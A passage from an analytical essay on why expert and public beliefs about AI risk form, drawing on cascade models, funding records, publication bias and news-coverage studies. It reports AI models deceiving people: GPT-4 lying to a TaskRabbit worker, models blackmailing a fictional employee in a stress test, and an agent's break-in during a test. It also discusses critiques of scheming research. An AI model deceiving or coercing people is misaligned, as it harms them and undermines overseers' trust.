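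Their possible real-world example of a cascade reversing is a New Mexico village where hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 because the villagers decided it tasted worse. But they had eaten the corn by then, so they may have been learning from experience rather than abandoning a cascade.

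There is far more public news about AI than ten findings per thousand people. A pure information cascade is therefore a poor explanation for a view about AI that has lasted for years, unless the news supported the view or had little bearing on it. The news may have little bearing on views about extinction, because a year of chatbots behaving well is weak evidence about systems nobody has built.

### When the model applies to AI

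*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on which of these assumptions matter. Coarse answers matter here, as they do in reputational herding, because exact percentages would reveal each speaker's evidence. But a continuous range of options does not always prevent copying. In a model that Abhijit Banerjee also published in 1992, people choose from such a range but still copy because they gain only by choosing exactly the right answer.

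Copying can also return if the range of answers has a ceiling. If 75 percent is the highest answer allowed, people who believe 80 percent and 95 percent will both say 75. Hubinger's "above 10 percent" hides information in a similar way, because someone who believed 11 percent and someone who believed 60 could both have said it. An open letter gives even less detail. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed one asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Someone deciding whether to add her name can see who has signed but not what each of them knows.

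Expertise can make a cascade worse. Suppose the first speaker in the example is right 70 percent of the time and everyone else is still right two times in three. Her judgment now outweighs the second person's own evidence, so he copies her even when his evidence disagrees, and so does everyone after him. Making the first speaker slightly better informed therefore raises the crowd's error rate from 20 percent to 30 percent. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in inverse order of seniority, and that some US Navy courts still use a similar order.

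Debate about AI has no such rule. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. A junior researcher with mild doubts could reasonably have deferred to him. If hundreds did, their agreement would add almost no information beyond his estimate.

Very strong private evidence can break a cascade at any point. This can't happen in the example, where nobody's evidence is right more than two times in three. But an engineer who has watched a model sabotage its own safeguards, or who has seen the test logs and knows that a reported sabotage was a software bug, has no reason to follow the crowd. Overconfident people also help break cascades, because they trust their own evidence too much to copy others, and acting on it reveals it to everyone else.

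### Repetition, approval and the people who start cascades

Bikhchandani and colleagues model listeners who reason statistically and give no weight to a claim that merely copies another, but real listeners are not always so careful. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start with the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They suggest that Americans fear industrial waste dumps more than deer because the media report constantly on dumps and rarely on deer, although collisions with deer killed about 100 people in 1996.

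An availability cascade has an informational part and a reputational part. In the informational part, people who know little about a risk come to believe in it because others seem to, and each new believer makes the claim more familiar to the next person. Even one person repeating the claim can have this effect. Conviction can therefore keep growing without new evidence, whereas in the simpler model it would stay at 80 percent.

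In the reputational part, Kuran and Sunstein distinguish a person's private judgement of a risk from what she is willing to say about it in public. For example, an official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may call it serious in case public opinion later turns against anyone who looked weak on the environment. People here worry about seeming callous or disloyal, rather than incompetent as in reputational herding. As some doubters go quiet, the others hear less agreement and start to wonder what they have missed, so insincere statements can change what people privately believe.

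The pressure depends on the audience. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to sceptical advisers and plays it up to reporters who want a good story. An AI researcher could be in the same position if colleagues at their laboratory worry about AI risk and colleagues in their university department dismiss it. Cascades can also form separately in different groups, so AI safety researchers could become alarmed while software investors became reassured.

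Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953, and a neighbourhood later grew up around it. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but said they posed no threat. The local newspaper was running frightening stories by then, and a resident named Lois Gibbs began going door to door to organise protests. The state and federal governments eventually agreed to relocate more than 900 families. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the work. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

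Kuran and Sunstein call Gibbs an *availability entrepreneur*, someone who understands how such cascades work and tries to start one to advance an agenda. She and her neighbours decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which she described as "a way of keeping us in the news". Availability entrepreneurs can also work in business, government or the media, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. For example, corporations that want to limit lawsuits publicise unusually large damages awards.

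Part of this theory is an incentive explanation, because availability entrepreneurs spread a claim to gain from its spread, though the gain need not be money. Kuran and Sunstein write that groups with "a financial or ideological stake in policy control" can start the social pressure, which may then grow with help from the wider public. They also imagine journalists joining a campaign to build their reputations and politicians joining to look environmentally friendly. The approval that ordinary participants want is also a small reward, though nobody has to arrange it, so only the informational part of the theory works without any reward.

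Even if a fear of AI spread through an availability cascade, incentives may have played a part, so a critic would still need to ask who started the cascade and what they stood to gain. The same questions apply to reassurance, since a company that keeps announcing medical breakthroughs may be trying to make AI's benefits come to mind more easily than its dangers. Such campaigns can backfire. Kuran and Sunstein point out that some listeners would become more suspicious if a chemical industry spokesman joined a hundred other people in calling Love Canal harmless.

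Love Canal is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears. In early 1979, studies presented to Congress reported extremely high rates of miscarriage and disease in the area, and a 1980 study reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists later discredited this work, but at the time the press treated it as sound. Residents who believed it were responding to published evidence as well as to one another. Kuran and Sunstein also chose the case because it illustrates their theory, and they admit to exploiting their readers' availability heuristic.

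### One opinion counted many times

Deference can mislead people even when each act of deference is sensible. Someone with no time to study AI timelines is wise to adopt a careful forecaster's estimate. But a listener who hears that estimate from 20 people and treats it as 20 independent estimates will be too confident in it.

The size of the mistake depends on how closely people's errors are related. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The average of n equally reliable opinions is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

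effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from adding up the errors. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance (the average squared error) of a single estimate by n. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of r, they do not fully cancel, and the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large.

With 100 opinions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 / 50.5, or about two. Even a million opinions would not raise it above two, because the limit is 1/r, where r is the correlation. Suppose each person's estimate of when AI will do most human work is typically off by 10 years. A listener who treated 100 estimates as independent would expect their average to be off by about 1 year. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would typically be off by about 7 years.

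The post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* raises the suspicion that few people who state a timeline for AI have worked one out themselves, and that everyone treats everyone else's view as independent when it all stems from "the same (e.g.) ten people". People might then become too confident, or small groups might converge just because their members talk to each other. The post links to a survey asking people whom they defer to.

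Even if the guess were right, the effective sample could be smaller than ten. If 100 people deferred completely to ten independent forecasters, with ten followers each, their opinions would count as ten independent opinions. If 55 of them followed one forecaster and the other nine forecasters had 5 followers each, their opinions would count as about three.

People can also share errors without copying anyone's date. The post suggests that people say how they reached their view, for instance by putting their own numbers into "bio anchors", a forecasting method that estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need by comparing it with the brain. Two commenters disagreed about the method's merits but agreed that its estimates were far too high. If they were right, everyone who used it would have leaned towards late dates, even if they chose their numbers independently.

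The formula is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe r directly. Close agreement alone does not show that r is high, since forecasters who agree may share a mistake or may each have made only a small one. The post recommends asking people for their reasons, which helps because two people who cite the same report clearly share a source.

### Agreement without copying

People who never speak to one another can still converge if they see the same evidence. Suppose a published test result is four times as likely if advanced AI is dangerous as if it is not. Someone who put the probability of danger at 1 percent should move to about 4 percent, someone at 5 percent to about 17 percent, and someone at 20 percent to 50 percent, so all three become more worried on the same day. Kuran and Sunstein distinguish a similar phenomenon, "a sudden collective shift by independent actors", from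 a cascade.

The three people in this example still disagree after updating, and the person who was most worried before the test is still the most worried afterwards. In an information cascade, by contrast, everyone ends up giving the same verdict. Timing is a less reliable clue, because news reaches people at different speeds and some wait for confirmation, so independent reactions to one event can look like a belief spreading from person to person.

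People can reason independently and still rely on the same evidence. If they all rely on one test and it is faulty, they will all be wrong, so their agreement should count as evidence from only one test. Incentives can also affect this shared evidence if a company chooses which tests outsiders see.

Agreement within a field can also come from who joins it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 computer science graduates think AI could cause human extinction. If 20 percent of them and 1 percent of the others go into AI safety research, the field gets 200 recruits who hold that belief and 90 who don't. About 69 percent of the recruits hold it, compared with 10 percent of all the graduates, even though nobody has changed their mind. The arithmetic is the same as for a publication filter, with joining rates in place of publication rates.

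A company that builds AI as fast as possible might attract the opposite group. If 1 percent of the worried graduates and 4 percent of the others joined it, fewer than 3 percent of its recruits would fear extinction. Surveys of the safety researchers and the company's engineers would then produce very different results about what experts think, even though both groups came from the same graduating class.

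The worried graduates may still be right, and some may be worried because they studied the arguments closely. But the share of worried people in the field would not be new evidence of danger, because it would partly reflect who applied. Researchers could check for this effect by asking people what they believed before they joined and whether they have changed their minds since.

### What each explanation predicts

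Comparing the explanations requires cases where only one factor changes, and these are rare in public debate. An alarming incident gives people evidence, but it also brings attention and funding to those who study such incidents. The most useful cases are those where incentives change while the evidence mostly stays the same, or the reverse, such as a new grant programme in a quiet year for research or a surprising test result at a company whose pay and policies stay the same. Researchers can't rerun a public debate with the speakers in a different order, but they can vary who goes first in laboratory experiments.

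Private opinions are as important to measure as public ones. If a reward changes what people say at conferences but not what they write in anonymous surveys, insincerity is a better explanation than motivated belief. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

| Explanation | Rewards change, evidence does not | Evidence changes, rewards do not | Order of speakers changes |
|---|---|---|---|
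| Deliberate exaggeration | Public claims shift; private views do not | Public claims move less than private views | Little effect |
| Sincere but motivated belief | Public and private views both shift, perhaps slowly | People accept welcome news faster than unwelcome news | Little effect |
| Selecting who is hired or heard | Different people get jobs and airtime; individuals keep their views | Individuals update, but the prominent ones remain unrepresentative | Little effect, unless early arrivals do the choosing |
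| Choosing which true findings to publicise | The mix of published findings shifts; the full set of results does not | More findings of the new kind appear, with the same slant | Little effect |
| Reputational herding | A smaller penalty for being wrong alone brings more open disagreement | Public views lag behind private ones | A different first speaker can produce a different consensus |
| Information cascade | No effect while people still want to be right | A modest public finding can end the copying | The same private evidence can produce the opposite consensus |
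| Availability cascade: repetition | No effect if coverage stays the same | Vivid, repeated news moves people more than dry corrections do | Early, memorable stories have a lasting effect |
| Availability cascade: social approval | Public claims follow approval; private views may follow later | Public views resist contrary evidence | Early voices shape what people feel able to say |
| Availability cascade: entrepreneurs | Campaigns grow where there is more to gain | Campaigners promote the findings that suit them | Whoever campaigns first has an advantage |
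| Deference | No effect unless the trusted person's view changes | Followers move after the people they trust | Little effect; whom people trust matters more |
| Shared evidence | No effect | People move in the same direction but still differ | No effect once everyone has seen all the evidence |
| Joining a field because of existing beliefs | Higher pay attracts people who care less about the cause, so average worry in a safety field falls | Insiders and outsiders both move, and a gap remains | No effect |

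## Records of researchers' funding, jobs and publications

People working on AI safety were already arguing in 2019, before ChatGPT, about whether money leads people to predict shorter AI timelines. Many well-known AI researchers still described human-level AI as a distant prospect at the time. Grants, contracts and published papers show who was rewarded and for what, but it is much harder to learn from them whether a reward changed anyone's mind.

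### Do rewards make AI timelines shorter?

The argument that incentives shape researchers' predictions starts with fundraising, since a researcher who expects success soon can ask for more money than one who expects it in fifty years. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that scientists would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project with a planned budget of more than a billion euros, but no one had simulated a human brain by 2019.

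Fear of a rival can raise money too. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the US Defense Department started a large programme of its own. The Japanese project missed many of its goals, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had overstated the threat to win government support. An AI company makes a similar appeal when it says it must build powerful AI before a careless competitor does.

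The second step is to keep the reasons secret. Suppose an organisation says that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) is probably less than 20 years away, but that it can't explain why because the explanation would help others build AGI sooner. Outsiders can't check this, and an organisation with no good reasons would say the same thing.

The last step of the argument is that optimistic plans will always dominate the discussion if only people with their own plan for building AGI may criticise the existing ones. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods then popular would not produce real intelligence, and he recalled that colleagues in AI were afraid to be seen having lunch with him. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pressed his criticisms of deep learning in 2018, prominent researchers complained that he offered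 no alternative. The argument's proponents have used words like "scam", but they mostly mean motivated belief rather than conscious lying.

Opponents replied that many of the people with short timelines in 2019 worked at nonprofits or universities, so the motives of technology executives did little to explain their views. But nonprofits and universities sell advice, and a technology that seems dangerous creates demand for it. Opponents also argued that some people had incentives to say AGI was remote. Academics who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after periods of hype, worried that bold predictions would damage the field's credibility. It was also profitable to say that AGI was remote but that narrower AI would transform every industry, since this attracted investment without raising awkward questions about safety.

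The strongest reply is that anyone could compile a persuasive list of pressures towards long timelines, or towards almost any other belief. A listener would therefore expect to find a persuasive list of pressures towards short timelines whether or not timelines were too short on balance, so finding one should barely change her mind. Some lists are more convincing than others, but she would still need to weigh even a strong one against the pressures in the other direction before reaching a conclusion.

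Hostility to Marcus does not show that the field favoured short timelines. Several of the researchers who argued with him agreed that deep learning had serious limits, but objected that he was claiming credit for a point they had already made. Yann LeCun, one of those who answered him, was saying publicly at the time that truly intelligent machines were very far off.

People can also have honest reasons for secrecy, as a physicist would have had after working out in 1939 how to build an atomic bomb. A forecaster in that position could still publish her probabilities and say how much of her reasoning she was withholding. Secrecy might even bias published arguments towards long timelines, because only people who think AGI is close have a reason to keep quiet about how it might arrive.

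AI has since advanced much faster than many sceptics expected, and one sceptic has conceded that the enthusiasts of 2019 were broadly right about AI's importance, whatever their incentives. The promoters of the Fifth Generation scare had similar incentives and were wrong, so knowing that a short timeline would raise money did little to show which group was right.

*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes a more recent accusation in the opposite direction, against Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources). The post claims that Open Philanthropy badly estimated when advanced AI would arrive and how likely superintelligence was to ruin humanity. It also claims that these beliefs controlled funding and were promoted at the expense of saner views.

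A commenter on *Contradict my take* defends Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 her median estimate for transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was 2050. The commenter doubts that her estimate has held up worse than the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI could cause extinction. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Critics have thus accused the same community of funders and nonprofits of rewarding alarm and of rewarding complacency, and readers can't tell from a grant list alone which accusation is right.

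Better evidence could come from asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating, a proposal made during the 2019 dispute. If researchers with long timelines mostly felt free to say so and those with short timelines did not, the pressure would be against short timelines. Comparing people's private forecasts with what they tell funders would give even better evidence. Once the outcomes are known, anyone could check whether forecasters who depended on the same kind of funder erred in the same direction.

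### Who pays for research on AI risk

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and called it probably the largest funder of the field. That same year, the British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, but this was a budget for building a public body over several years.

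AI companies look like minor funders of research on AI risk if only their grants are counted, but they could be the largest if their own safety teams are included. They do not generally publish comparable accounts of what those teams cost. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. A few months earlier it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its own team working on the control of superintelligence, which would have been worth far more than the grants. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received that much computing power.

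These figures are nearly three years old and measure different things, so adding them up wouldn't give reliable shares for philanthropy, companies and governments. Some of the money also belongs to more than one category. For example, the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that the AI Security Institute launched in 2025, had backing from the Canadian government, philanthropists, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

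The funders and the companies also have personal ties. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account, but it doesn't show whether the ties affected the grant.

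In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and hold together a community with shared moral convictions, whose members spread into companies, universities and government. For example, a student might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from a charity, win a prize and take a job at an organisation that the same donors support. That path rewards commitment at every stage, but it would also suit someone who was already convinced before she found the forum.

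Funders do not always award prizes to people who agree with them. Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest in 2023 to test its own views about AI, and both first prizes went to essays that argued against alarm. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The other rejected a popular comparison between human evolution and a sudden loss of control over AI. Ordinary grants may follow different rules from a contest that invites criticism, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Open Philanthropy pays only for alarm.

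People who worry about company funding usually worry that it leads researchers to play down risks. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that, of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace at four leading North American universities, more than half had received money from these companies. They argued that such money can improve a company's image, influence which questions academics study and help the company find sympathetic academics. They did not show that the funding changed what academics said. A professor can take a company's money because she can't otherwise afford the computers she needs, and still criticise the company.

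Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A study of university grants would now miss most of industry's influence on research, because companies employ so many researchers directly.

### Paying people to say nothing

OpenAI's old exit agreements are the best-documented case of a reward for silence. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Those who signed were also barred from revealing that the agreement existed. Within days OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit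 papers and released most former staff from it.

The secrecy clause mattered because outsiders who didn't know about the penalty couldn't take it into account when interpreting former staff's silence. A former employee who has promised not to disparage OpenAI can still say that AI might kill everyone, but she can't safely say that OpenAI skipped a particular safety test. The general warning is almost impossible to check, whereas another employee or a document could confirm the claim about the test. Non-disparagement terms could therefore leave the public with many vague warnings from insiders and few of the details needed to evaluate them.

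In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter asking for protection when they raise concerns about risk. The letter is consistent with people speaking more freely once a penalty is removed, but one letter isn't enough to isolate that effect. The publicity over the exit agreements would also have encouraged people to speak, and several safety researchers had just left OpenAI.

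Staff equity is a less obvious restraint. Employees who resign early can forfeit unvested shares, as Coxon did, and those who stay have a reason not to lower the value of their shares. If investors see danger as a sign of power, however, employees with shares would gain from sounding alarmed about AI in general. Equity discourages claims that would hurt the company, but it is unclear which claims about AI risk would do so.

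Anthropic's share sale in November may help show whether equity has kept employees from criticising the company, since those who can freely sell their shares have less to lose from speaking out. If it has, specific criticism from staff should become more common as they sell, even in months without new evidence of danger. If nothing changes, perhaps they had little to add, or loyalty and the wish to keep their jobs mattered more than the shares.

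### Whether published findings lean towards alarm

If incentives affect what researchers publish, their effects should be visible in the research. In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil looked for hidden assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for work that mentioned AI alongside phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They cut 233 results to 81 by removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject, and at least two of the three authors read each remaining paper.

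Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware. Others gave probabilities for unprecedented events, such as a 5 percent chance of AGI within the next few years. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make authors look like experts who can calculate the future. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI development depends on.

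This is evidence that weak arguments about extinction can pass peer review, but not that research on AI leans towards alarm. The search terms selected papers about catastrophe, which people who think AI is harmless have little reason to write. Bareis and colleagues also did not count how many of the 81 papers expressed alarm, scepticism or uncertainty.

The collection includes sceptics. In one paper, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that hardware limits and declining research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence implausible. Bareis and colleagues report another paper's speculation that AI agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. This reassuring figure is no better supported than the frightening ones. At least four papers cite the same expert survey on when human-level AI will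 arrive, so their agreement on a date should not count as four separate findings.

Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether an author has a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI, but do not suggest asking who gains from drawing attention away from it. They also ask, but do not answer, whether publishers that depend on citation counts are vulnerable to sensational claims. Answering that would require examining the papers that journals rejected as well as those they accepted.

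Much of the research that has alarmed the public is missing from such reviews because it first appears in preprints and blog posts. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised experiments on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discussed as evidence for scheming had yet been formally peer reviewed. All twelve worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, which exists largely because governments worry about advanced AI, so they had no obvious career reason to play down the danger.

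They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers who had raised such animals like children collected similar stories. These researchers stood to gain fame if they were right. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared their hopes and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded every interaction between Nim and his trainers, and the videos showed the trainers unknowingly prompting the signs they wanted. Funding for the field collapsed after he published. Terrace began with much the same incentives as his colleagues, but he avoided their mistake because he kept a complete record that included the failures.

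Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the scheming research:

- Researchers rely too much on anecdotes. In a well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind, so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.
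- Many studies lack proper comparisons. In one, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. This may show only that models follow instructions.
- Researchers have not agreed on what would count as scheming. A model with two conflicting instructions may waver between them, which sounds sinister if one is to shut down and trivial if both are about which dessert to recommend.
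- Papers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when a simpler explanation would do. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model might just have played badly.

Summerfield and colleagues also suspect motivated reasoning. A small, overlapping group of researchers wrote most of the papers, and its members had already argued that AGI could arrive soon. Summerfield and colleagues accept that most of these researchers are sincerely worried, but say the worry could lead them to over-interpret results. The overlap is easy to verify from the papers, but the effect on their conclusions is harder to verify because Summerfield and colleagues did not ask a disinterested group to interpret the same results.

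Researchers working on scheming accepted much of this. One who had worked on four of the criticised papers agreed that researchers need control conditions to measure how often a model is likely to misbehave. He saw less need for them in "red-teaming", where testers search for failures, because a single failure disproves the claim that a model always behaves as intended. A similar defence applies to the best-known experiment, in which models blackmailed a fictional employee. Its designers said openly that the scenario was an artificial stress test, and researchers can't always predict how journalists will retell a result.

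He was least sympathetic to the complaint about language. Strategic deception means making someone believe something you believe is false, so it is hard to describe without mentioning beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, who don't share the intentions of the villains they play. The reply is that users deal with the character, so what the character is inclined to do matters.

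Both sides are right about different claims. One vivid failure shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Readers are misled when a newspaper or another paper's introduction cites that one failure as evidence of a tendency. Careful researchers can write an accurate paper and still gain attention when others misreport it.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes two tests whose errors went unnoticed until the researchers read the transcripts by hand. In one finding, an automated detector raised a false alarm because of its code. The post argues that when researchers look for hidden intent, the behaviour they choose to measure determines their conclusion. A company hoping to report a safe model could therefore choose to measure a behaviour that its model rarely shows.

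*Lessons from a Chimp* is also over a year old. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had a real victim, so the objection that researchers wrote a fictional story for the model to act out does not apply in the same way. It still happened during a test, and we cannot infer from it how often agents would do this elsewhere.

In July 2026, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposed rules that would make such problems easier to spot. Researchers would report failed and null results alongside successes. They would also disclose their funding, conflicts of interest, and any special access to a model that an outsider trying to repeat the work would lack. At least one independent team would have to try to refute any major safety claim. In a letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng similarly encourages people to state their own motives, and declares that he strongly favours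 open-source AI.

Navaie also checked ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks substantively, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Only one met his standard for transparency. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and he classified the papers alone, but finding none in ten suggests that fewer than about 28 percent of such papers cite independent checks. He plans a larger study in which a second person also classifies the papers.

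Navaie wants readers to treat every claim that a system is safe as if it were false, because a mistaken reassurance could be catastrophic. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to release a dangerous product. But if journals applied it to publication, reassuring results would need stronger evidence than alarming ones, and alarming results would be overrepresented in the published record. Summerfield and colleagues reject the related idea that high stakes justify accepting weaker evidence of scheming. They warn that letting the stakes influence how people read the evidence encourages groupthink. One way to address both concerns would be to judge alarming and reassuring results by the same standard for publication, and apply the stricter standard only when deciding which products to release.

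### Money that follows opinion

Even complete records of funding could not show that money changed anyone's views, because a funder may pick people who already agree with it. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants, and half of them expect AGI within ten years. If the funder supports 20 of those 50 and 5 of the others, 80 percent of the grant holders will have expected AGI within ten years before they received any money.

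Recording every applicant's forecast before the funding decision would help show whether grants change researchers' views. Suppose 5 funded and 45 rejected applicants had long timelines, and a year later 2 of the funded and 18 of the rejected have shortened them. That is 40 percent of each group, so new evidence is a better explanation than money. If only 4 of the 45 had shortened theirs, the grant, or the colleagues and conferences that came with it, would be a more likely explanation. Five funded researchers would be too few for a firm conclusion, but a large funder could pool several years of applications.

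A funder can also change the published record without changing any researcher's opinions. If it pays for 50 studies of deception by AI models and none of how reliably models follow ordinary instructions, readers will learn a great deal about deception, even if the researchers report every result honestly. An AI company that pays for 50 studies of AI in medicine would shape the record in the same way.

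The cleanest test of how funding affects researchers' claims would be a lottery among applicants whom reviewers rate about equally, since chance would then decide who got the money. The British Academy already awards some small research grants this way. If a funder of AI risk research did the same and tracked the public and private forecasts of funded and unfunded applicants, it could measure how much its money changed what they believed and what they said. The test would still miss researchers who never applied because they assumed the funder would dislike their views.

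## Studies of news coverage and records of journalists' access

Most people hear researchers' and companies' claims about AI from journalists, who have their own incentives. In June 2023, *Time* magazine printed "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the A and I in "HUMANITY" highlighted. Some critics see that cover as typical of a press that sells fear. Some researchers who study the news say that journalists mostly repeat what AI companies announce. Counting articles can help test both descriptions.

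### Which harms get reported

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world. They used 40 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "facial recognition" and "self-driving car", to find English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The search returned 921,057 links. They dropped sites that weren't on a list of established news outlets, which left 178,172 links, and were able to download 31,252 articles. The others had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

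The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out the articles that described an effect of AI on people and summarise each harm. GPT-4o found harms in 12,385 articles, about 40 percent of those downloaded. It sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers compared its sorting with their own on 300 harms, and it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. This check matters because OpenAI has a stake in how the public sees AI's harms.

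The table shows the percentage of each country's harm articles that reported each kind of risk. Columns add up to more than 100 because one article can report several harms.

| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
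| Discrimination and toxicity | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

In every country except Israel, the two largest categories were socioeconomic harms and misuse, which cover familiar problems such as lost jobs, inequality, scams and propaganda. In Israel, misuse was the largest category and discrimination was second, narrowly ahead of socioeconomic harms. Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries in every category except privacy and security. They suggest that history may explain some of these differences, for example that debates about the legacy of apartheid encourage South African coverage of discrimination. But the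 Daily Maverick supplied 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post supplied 190 of the 266 Israeli ones, so the results for each of these two countries may instead reflect one newspaper's editorial choices.

The researchers also sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported misuse in 43 percent of their articles on AI harms, compared with 36 percent for left-leaning outlets, and discrimination in 36 percent, compared with 25 percent. They reported socioeconomic and environmental harms less often, in 26 percent of these articles, compared with 37 percent for left-leaning outlets.

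Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often meant different things by the same harm. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini drew America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. This is roughly what the models of slanted news predict when readers disagree. But the right-leaning group has only about 460 articles, and a quarter come from NewsBusters, a site dedicated to exposing liberal bias in the media, so that one site could account for much of the group's coverage of biased chatbots.

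The MIT list has no separate category for extinction, so the table can't show how much of the news is about it. Stories about extinction fall under system safety, along with stories about chatbots that give unreliable answers. About a fifth of American harm articles were in that category. Within that category, left-leaning outlets focused on unreliable systems and right-leaning outlets on catastrophe.

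### Is extinction a large share of AI news?

The same three researchers did count existential risk separately in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They analysed 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, of which 16,312 reported harms. Of the articles that reported harms, 51 percent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 33 percent covered legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations, and 7 percent covered existential risk. Existential risk therefore appeared in just under 3 percent of all the articles. Even that count is generous, because the category included any loss of control over AI that led to war or cyber conflict.

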